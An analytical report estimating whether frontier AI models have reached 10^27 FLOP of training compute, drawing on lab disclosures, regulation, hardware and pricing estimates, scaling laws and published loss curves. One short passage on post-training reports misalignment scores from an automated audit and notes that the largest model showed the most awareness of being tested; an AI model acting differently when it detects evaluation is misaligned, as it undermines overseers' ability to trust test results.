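Comparing Grok 5 with Grok 4 narrows the range a little. If Grok 5 has twice as many parameters, activates the same share of them and processes as many tokens at every stage of training, its compute would be twice Grok 4's, or 10^27 FLOP on Epoch's estimate. If xAI also increased the tokens in proportion to the parameters, the total would be 2 × 10^27. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, a model that makes full use of 10^27 FLOP probably needs at least 5 to 10 trillion total parameters. Grok 5 is therefore about the right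 size for the threshold, and Musk's statements are the best public reason to expect a qualifying model from any named developer, though they would be much better evidence if they included a token count.

### Why the number is secret

A rival that knows a model's performance and training compute can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. If the model took little compute, the rival learns that there are better methods to look for, and if it took a lot, that it could catch up by buying more chips. McCandlish accepted that publishing even a rough ceiling would help competitors, but thought the matter had become too important for secrecy.

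Anthropic has been similarly cautious about disclosing its methods. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, it told the public that the details of the advance behind Mythos's sudden improvement were "research-sensitive" and gave more of them to external reviewers. A few outsiders may therefore know things about Mythos that would help settle the forecasting question but be unable to share them.

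Labs are more willing to disclose their training compute when the figure helps them. A low figure makes Anthropic's researchers look good and supports its position on regulation, while Musk benefits from a high one because xAI has promoted itself on the size of its clusters and models. For a lab like OpenAI, disclosing a figure above 10^27 would help competitors estimate what its best model cost and give regulators a reason to scrutinize it more closely. The public is therefore more likely to hear about the first model to pass 10^27 FLOP if SpaceXAI trains it.

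### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of these models but must keep business secrets confidential, and the training summary that developers must publish covers data rather than compute. The Commission could therefore learn that a model had passed 10^27 FLOP without the public finding out.

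American state laws use a higher threshold and require less disclosure about compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with a similar law in Illinois and describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, accompany each new frontier model with a report on its uses and risks, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts fine-tuning and RL towards the 10^26 but doesn't require developers to publish the total.

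Compliance with SB 53 therefore shows at most that a model passed 10^26 FLOP, and it is weak evidence even of that, because labs publish similar reports for models below the threshold. No federal requirement fills the gap, because the Biden administration's executive order, which made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, is no longer in force.

McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the state thresholds exclude many models. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, most were not legally frontier models. McCandlish said the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they relied on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, would bring in more models, but the public would learn nothing more about runs of 10^27 FLOP unless legislators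 also required developers to publish their training compute.

### How much silence counts

A lab's silence is stronger evidence against a 10^27 FLOP model if the lab would be likely to announce one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain lab has already released such a model. If the lab would announce the figure 80 per cent of the time, silence should lower the estimate to 8 per cent. If it would do so only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to 26 per cent. American labs now behave much more like the second case, so the lack of an announcement is only slight evidence that no such model exists.

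Developers' silence about training compute does far more to lower the chance of an official "Yes", because the outcome then depends on Epoch AI's estimates, and Anthropic has just said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. An estimator who takes that seriously will be slower to enter a large figure for Fable or Mythos. McCandlish named no models, so the statement can't settle what those figures should be.

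The labs may become more open, though not necessarily before the deadline. Within a two-week period, OpenAI and Anthropic both published data they had long kept secret, and each said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawbacks of disclosure. Both have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could check training compute directly, but forecasters would benefit only if the labs let the evaluators publish what they found.

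## What outside analysts estimate for undisclosed models

No developer has announced a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so the case that one has already happened rests on outside estimates. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Vladimir Nesov both estimated that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about that much compute. Greenblatt later halved his guess. In December, after a statement from Anthropic, Nesov cut his estimates for Anthropic's models by about three quarters. The largest Claude models on sale now seem to have been trained with closer to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, though by the same reasoning Anthropic's next run would still exceed 10^27 FLOP.

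### How to estimate a hidden run

The most direct method is to calculate the compute from the hardware, which works best when the developer has disclosed the chips and the training dates. Even then, utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent and the number format could be BF16 or FP8, so the highest plausible estimate is 3.3 times the lowest. When a developer has disclosed nothing, outsiders usually assume that a very large run takes three to four months, according to the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

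Prices give a clue to a model's size, because reading a customer's text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Nesov assumed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had 650 billion active parameters. Reading a million tokens would then take 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which one of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips can do in 28 minutes at 60 per cent utilisation. That costs 57 cents at Nesov's figure of $1.23 per chip-hour, and Anthropic charges $5 for the same million tokens. An analyst who knows the price and has a good estimate of the profit margin can work backwards to the number of active parameters, then assume a ratio of tokens to parameters to estimate the training compute. Speed also gives a clue, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory as they generate text, so a larger model generates text more slowly on the same hardware.

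An analyst who uses this method and is wrong about the active parameters by a factor of 2 will be wrong about the compute by a factor of 4. Labs also change prices for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 but $5 for Opus 4.5, which was also faster. If the price cut had come from size alone, Opus 4.5 would have needed a ninth of Opus 4.1's training compute. One LessWrong commenter concluded that Opus 4.5 was a much smaller model, but Nesov thought that both used the same base model and that Anthropic had moved to more suitable chips.

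Benchmark scores are a third source of estimates. Epoch AI fits a curve of scores against compute for each benchmark and takes the median of the resulting estimates. To test the method, Epoch left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient Chinese model, was 4.6 times its true compute, and the estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low.

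Benchmark estimates also go out of date. As methods improve, new models need less training compute to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score better than their training compute would suggest. These problems affect nearly every frontier model of 2026.

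As a last resort, analysts start from all the computing capacity a lab owns or rents and guess how much went into one model. Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's chip count from its disclosed power capacity, but OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its chips it gave to a single run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could do over 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, using 16-bit arithmetic. In about ten weeks, the same site could have trained one model with 10^27 FLOP, almost 50 models of GPT-4's size, or none if the lab used it to serve customers. Total capacity therefore gives an upper limit on a model's compute, and the true figure can easily be ten times lower.

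### Epoch's estimate for Grok 4

Even the record holder's figure is an outside estimate. Epoch AI worked it out roughly as follows:

1. It started from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3, which its list of large models puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. It made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up from there. xAI had said that it spent ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.
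3. This gave 246 million H100-hours of training, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. Epoch's figure for the compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
4. At $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the run cost about $490 million.
5. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for the other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and three quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum. The total came to 310 gigawatt-hours.

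Epoch also calculated the cost from the price of the chips, their loss of value during the run and the cost of electricity, and again got $490 million. This supports the price per chip-hour but not the compute estimate, because both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours.

Epoch acknowledges that xAI's public statements "are often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant. "Ten times as much" RL is informative only if we know how much RL Grok 3 had, and it is unclear whether xAI meant chip-hours or operations. The difference matters because RL performs fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining. Suppose that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s for three months, as Nesov believes, and then spent the same chip time on RL. Pretraining would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, and RL would add only a fifth to a third of that, bringing the total to about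 4 × 10^26. If RL instead doubled Grok 3's entire 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the total would be 9.2 × 10^26, just short of the threshold.

Epoch's own figures for Grok 4 are also only roughly consistent. At full BF16 speed, 246 million H100-hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so a total of 5 × 10^26 implies 57 per cent utilisation, which is above Epoch's usual range. At 40 per cent, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. Some use of FP8 would explain the gap. All of these readings put Grok 4 below 10^27, and the more plausible ones put it at half that or less.

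### What Epoch has published for newer models

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has no entry for Claude Mythos, Claude Fable, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Grok 5. Their absence means little, because the newest models on the list date from mid-2025. But in July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Epoch still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and it had not changed this by September. If Epoch had figures for Mythos or GPT-5.5 by then, they were no higher than Grok 4's.

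Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 1.6 × 10^25. It lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3 as probably above 10^25 but declined to give numbers, for the reasons that rule out the benchmark method. Google has disclosed too little about its later models for Epoch to use the hardware method instead.

The only estimate for GPT-6 is a 2025 prediction by Epoch AI that OpenAI would train it on more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had worked out how to scale up post-training productively. Epoch lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-6 could have used 15 times as much and still fallen short of 10^27.

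### The case that Mythos had reached 10^27

*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic trained Mythos with "around 1e27 FLOPs based on Anthropic's overall compute supply". It adds that Epoch's long-term trend would predict roughly the same amount. This match is weak support for the guess, since the trend describes the largest models from any developer and can't show which lab trained one. The article also reports that a search for reliable compute estimates for recent models found none.

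Greenblatt then lowered the figure after calculating from the hardware. The cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025, which at full speed could do 1.7 × 10^27 FP8 operations a month. If Anthropic used a third of the chips for three months at 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov, commenting on Greenblatt's post, got a higher answer by the same method. At the end of 2025 each leading lab had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in total, and Nesov supposed that 300 megawatts went to one run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2 chips, and either set has a peak speed of about 4 × 10^20 FP8 FLOP/s. Three months is 7.9 million seconds. The calculation is then:

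4 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Nesov thought this could apply to Mythos and Spud. Spud was OpenAI's internal name for a model it finished around March 2026, which was probably the basis of GPT-5.5. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time and then all four together.

| Input | Nesov's value | Lower value | Total | Higher value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
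| Power for the run | 300 MW | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 600 MW | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Length | 3 months | 2 months | 8 × 10^26 | 4 months | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 9 × 10^26 | 50% | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 | 6 × 10^26 | FP8 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| All four | | | 1.6 × 10^26 | | 4.2 × 10^27 |

Any one of the lower values would bring the total below 10^27 FLOP. The power figure is the weakest input because Anthropic had never said what share of its chips it used for a single model. The calculation shows that Anthropic could have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025, but not that it did.

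10^27 FLOP became a common figure for the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November, four days before Anthropic's statement, that a 10^25 threshold was about 100 times below the level of the leading models. That implies about 10^27 FLOP for those models.

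### How Anthropic's statement changed the estimates

Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models contradicted what Nesov had believed about Opus, the next size down from Mythos. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and concluded in backslashN's thread that some of them, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, must be below 10^26. The estimate was therefore at least three times too high. These are Nesov's old and new assumptions for Opus 4:

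| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Training hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Compute by the standard formula | 3 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The hardware method gives the same two totals if each run lasted three months at 40 per cent utilisation. It also shows that the correction is fourfold because Anthropic used half as many chips as Nesov had thought, and each chip did half as many operations because it was working in BF16.

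The change in serving utilisation follows from the price method. A smaller model costs less to serve, so Anthropic's profit margins at its actual prices should be higher than outside reports suggest. To reconcile the reported margins with a model half the size, Nesov would have needed to assume the chips ran at only about 30 per cent of capacity when serving customers. Changing several assumptions by smaller amounts seemed more plausible.

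Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of the new assumptions, and other assumptions would also fit the statement. If Nesov had kept FP8 and 120 tokens per parameter, a model with 370 billion active parameters would take 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov is still guessing which number format Anthropic uses for training.

Nesov had assumed that Mythos took four times as much compute as Opus, so the lower estimate for Opus also lowers the one for Mythos. If that ratio is right and Opus took less than 10^26 FLOP, Mythos took less than 4 × 10^26, whatever the number format. To reach 10^27, Mythos would need more than ten times the compute of Opus, and so more than three times the active parameters if both models were trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. That is unlikely, because Anthropic charges only twice as much per token for Mythos 5 as for Opus 4.8. Nesov now mentions 3 × 10^26 FLOP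 in BF16 as a possibility for Fable 5.0, which is in the same top tier as Mythos, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same base model with more training.

Nesov similarly lowered the estimate for the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. The old estimate for a 2027 frontier model was 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, and the new one is about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. Reaching the new figure in three months at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 490,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the capacity that outside forecasts imply for Anthropic at the end of 2026. RL would add to the total compute. But the new estimate is only 1.5 times the threshold, and Nesov's last set of estimates for Anthropic was wrong by a factor of 3 or more.

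Epoch's estimate for Opus 4 has held up better. Epoch gave a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes Nesov's revised number. Anthropic had already corrected a writer in 2025, whose note about Claude 3.7 Sonnet was republished by Willison. Outsiders have thus twice overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which is likely to happen when they infer it from the chips a lab has or from how good its models are.

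### Whether the same correction applies to other labs

A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 98,000 H100s for three months in BF16. On the revised figures, that is 8 per cent of the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which suggests how much it commits to its largest models. Applying the same share to the other labs gives a rough test of how far the lesson from Anthropic applies to them.

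OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and was on course to have about four times as many a year later, so it probably had around 3.5 million in mid-2026. In three months, eight per cent of those chips would do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16, or 1.8 × 10^27 in FP8. So even if OpenAI used as small a share of its chips as Anthropic, its summer runs could have been above or below 10^27 FLOP. The same share of the chips it had at the end of 2025 would put GPT-5.5 between 4 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

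OpenAI's pretraining seems to have changed substantially in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's published data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so RL can't explain the change. The cause must be more pretraining compute, better data, better methods or some mixture of them. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code might account for part of the fall.

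gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation that does involve larger runs. By this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while both its chips and its research ideas accumulated. Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the problems solved, OpenAI could train several larger models in quick succession, perhaps with overlapping runs. The five or six months that gw counts between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for another run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, and the account gives no FLOP figures, but it fits a company that had far more chips than its earlier models needed.

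Google is harder to judge. Eight per cent of Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in three months in BF16, or 8 × 10^26 in FP8, and its capacity has presumably grown since. Before 2026, Nesov suggested that a new generation of Google's own chips might allow Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5 to have tens of trillions of parameters by the end of the year. Training a model with 20 trillion parameters, an eighth of them active, on 60 tokens per active parameter would take 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Nesov now thinks that Opus 5.0 may have used less than 10^26, so his prediction seems to have failed for Opus, and Google has published nothing that would test it for Gemini.

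The lesson applies least to SpaceX, whose AI unit, xAI, has usually committed a much larger share of its chips to one model. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would have occupied about 114,000 chips for three months, or roughly half of the original Colossus cluster. Nesov thinks scale is the only advantage xAI can rely on. There is little sign that SpaceX has found ways to get more from small runs, as Anthropic did.

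### The candidates in order

The percentages below are rough judgements about training compute. They don't account for when each model is released or whether anyone outside the company learns how much compute it used.

| Model | Status | Rough estimate, FLOP | Chance of at least 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 1–2 × 10^27 | 65% |
| Anthropic's large run | Planned for January 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 60% |
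| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or its unreleased November model | One released, one internal | 0.9–1.8 × 10^27 | 45% |
| Gemini 4 | Released | Above 4 × 10^26 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | Released | 4–9 × 10^26 | 20% |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | Internal | 3 × 10^26 or more | 15% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Released | 3 × 10^26 | 10% |
| Grok 4 | Released | 3.5–5 × 10^26 | Under 5% |

Grok 5 comes first because the evidence for it is the most varied. Its announced size, a comparison with Grok 4 and the capacity of Colossus 2 all point to training compute near or above 10^27 FLOP. The main uncertainty is how many of its 6 trillion parameters are active. Anthropic's planned run has a similar central estimate, but that estimate rests on one analyst's reasoning, and the company could decide to train a smaller model.

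OpenAI's newest models rank third mainly because of the company's large fleet of chips and the fall in its loss. If OpenAI trains in FP8, these models are more likely than not to have passed 10^27 FLOP already. The case for Gemini 4 rests almost entirely on Google's computing capacity, and capacity has been a poor guide to model size elsewhere.

Anthropic's November model may be a weaker candidate for 10^27 FLOP than its performance suggests. 机器之心 reports that it has a much lower pretraining loss than earlier models and a clear lead over Fable 5.2 in overall capability. Nesov estimates that methods Anthropic developed in 2026 have the same effect as tripling the training compute, so the model could be about the size of Fable and be ahead because of those methods.

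These chances are correlated. If the leading labs have all moved their training to FP8, the estimates for OpenAI and Google both rise, and one of them has quite probably passed 10^27 FLOP already. If BF16 is still the norm and other labs have found the same efficiencies as Anthropic, only Grok 5 and Anthropic's January run are likely to reach 10^27 FLOP by mid-2027.

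## Whether larger training runs still pay

Anthropic has kept up with its rivals while training most of its 2026 models on less than 10^26 FLOP, so a lab needs a good reason to use 10^27 FLOP on one model. Larger runs still produce better models, and the improvement is fairly predictable. But in 2025 the labs found ways to improve their models with less compute, and they used those first.

### What a scaling law predicts

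A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit it to many small runs and extrapolate to large ones. The standard version comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the run, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A, B and the two exponents are constants that researchers estimate from their results.

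DeepMind's exponents were both roughly 0.3. Doubling compute lets a lab make N and D each 1.41 times as large, which cuts the two reducible terms by about a tenth, since 1.41^0.3 is 1.11. Going from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^27 is one such doubling. A 50-fold increase, from GPT-4's level to 10^27, would cut the reducible terms by 44 per cent. Total loss falls by less because the irreducible term, E, stays the same.

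*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports losses for four training runs that used about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. On private code that the models had not seen, loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. The last tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by less than half as much as the previous one.

A larger training run can still be worthwhile when returns per FLOP are falling, as long as the improvement is worth more than it costs. A 10^27 FLOP run now costs OpenAI or Anthropic only a few per cent of a year's compute bill, and small differences in loss can be worth a lot. On OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

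Anthropic has reported another benefit of stronger pretrained models, less misaligned behavior after post-training. In an automated audit of four models post-trained together, misalignment scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

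### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

By January 2025 some researchers doubted that larger pretraining runs would remain worthwhile. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that the approach "may be hitting a wall". A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about three times as much as GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

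GPT-4.5 was better than its reputation. It scored 137.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. That was higher than any earlier model without reasoning training; Claude 3.6 Sonnet (officially the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored 134.1. A scaling law would also have predicted a modest gain, since tripling compute cuts the reducible terms of the loss by only about 15 per cent.

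GPT-4.5 looked bad next to OpenAI's reasoning models, which were trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. The first full reasoning model, o1, scored 142.3 two months before GPT-4.5 came out, and o3 scored 146.8 two months after. According to OpenAI's figures, the base models behind both had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, which scored between 128 and 130.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch found that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such increase would have required at least 10^27 FLOP. GPT-5 still scored 150.0, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, which was released a month earlier and used about eight times the compute of GPT-4.5.

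Epoch and You gave two main reasons for the smaller run. First, OpenAI was short of chips. By You's estimate, it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which "would be pretty irresponsible" when customers and researchers needed them too. Second, the labs had spent so little on RL that a tenfold increase cost much less than a tenfold increase in pretraining, for a comparable improvement. OpenAI was under pressure to release something clearly better by the summer, and RL on a smaller base could produce that in time.

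Neither reason was likely to last. OpenAI planned to have more than a million GPUs online by the end of 2025, about twice as many as at the start of the year. Each tenfold increase in RL costs more than the last, and Epoch's researchers thought RL couldn't keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described pretraining as "waiting for reasoning to catch up", meaning that labs would return to it after making the early RL gains that took little compute. In the autumn of 2025, You expected the next 10^27 FLOP pretraining run no earlier than 2027. That estimate has so far held up better than the trend-based forecasts that put such a model in 2025 or early 2026.

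### Getting more from each FLOP

A lab can also improve a model by using compute more efficiently. An improvement that gives the same result with a third of the compute is a compute multiplier of 3. Epoch estimates that these improvements combine to a multiplier of about 3 each year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) shows how to estimate such a rate. It extends the scaling law above with terms that let newer models get more out of each parameter and token, then fits the extended formula to results from models of different years. An earlier study it cites found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

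Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han took a more direct approach in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) and trained the models themselves. They collected one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained combinations of the two at several sizes, up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better model design a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 times a year.

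That is well below Epoch's 3, and it is probably an underestimate for the big labs. The experiment covers only public methods and public data, and its biggest run was a hundred million times smaller than 10^27 FLOP. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or even hurt performance at small scale and become more valuable as training compute grows.

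Magic reports much bigger gains, but these are a developer's own results. It says its model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. To find the multiplier, Magic fitted a scaling law to its own four runs and read off the compute at which its loss equals the other model's. The answer depends heavily on the text:

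| Text that the models had not seen | Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Private code | 48 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 |
| Computer science papers | 120 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 |

Magic chose its training data to build a model for coding and AI research. It gives lower priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so the advantage should be smaller there. The comparison is also with open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic may already use many of the same methods. Magic's largest run used a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP in the forecasting question. But if a start-up can get even a tenfold gain from what it describes as tens of separate changes, a threefold gain each year is believable for labs with far more researchers.

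### What the labs did with the gains

Better methods can lead to smaller runs or to better models. If training efficiency triples each year, a lab in May 2027 could match the result of Grok 4's pretraining, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth as much. Or it could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP again and get a model that would have needed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2025 methods.

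Until 2025, the labs increased compute while also improving their methods. Epoch's trend of fivefold growth a year measures actual operations, so the efficiency gains from better methods came on top of it. Evidently, no lab used those gains to train a smaller flagship model.

Since then, labs appear to have taken a third course, getting better models from roughly the same compute. The loss of Anthropic's models fell steeply in 2026, even though most of its releases stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Opus 5.5, from its second-largest tier, has a lower loss than Mythos Preview, a model from its largest tier announced in April. GPT-5 is the clearest case of a flagship that took less compute than an earlier model from the same lab, in large part because OpenAI was short of chips.

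Scale still helps as methods improve, however. With any given set of methods, doubling the compute cuts the reducible terms of the loss by about a tenth, and if Davidson is right that many methods work better at larger scale, big runs may help even more than they used to. A lab with plenty of chips therefore has reason to use both better methods and more compute. Outsiders hoped to learn from the loss curves whether any lab has done so by now.

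### The published loss curves

OpenAI's curve shows log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token in a test text. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47 per cent.

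OpenAI used its own internal source code as the test text, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes. Anthropic's curve also plots loss against release date, but its losses are on a different scale. The table combines both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, all as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
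|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | not published |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
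| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared. They were measured on different texts, and Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, which alone makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The capability scores weren't measured in quite the same way either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions.

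Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little pretraining progress in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and continues in the unreleased model. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months to the November model. So pretraining still has plenty of room for improvement, and both labs have models that are better pretrained than any they sell.

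Some of OpenAI's acceleration may not be real. The company admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, which would also have to account for GPT-6.2 Astra's much higher capability score.

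### Why loss doesn't reveal compute

Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis. Without that version, outsiders can try to estimate training FLOP from the existing curve, but the curve supports few firm conclusions.

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 13 per cent lower than GPT-4.5's. On Magic's curve for code, a reduction of that size requires 25 to 100 times the compute, depending on the starting point. GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so Astra would have needed 1.6 × 10^27 to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI's methods had not improved in the 21 months between the two releases. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, Astra would have used between 2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's range of 2 to 6 times a year widens the estimate to between 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

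Only the top of that range is above the threshold. The estimate is weak evidence because it leaves out RL and uses the shape of another company's curve. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have produced the steep fall of 2026 without a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP.

Loss is a little more informative about GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz reads it as having about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI finished about a year earlier. With a year of improvements in its methods, OpenAI could have reached that loss with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates based on OpenAI's chip count put GPT-5.5 at several times 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the curve unless RL took most of the compute or OpenAI's methods had hardly improved. The methods may have hardly improved if gw is right that OpenAI had two years of trouble with pretraining.

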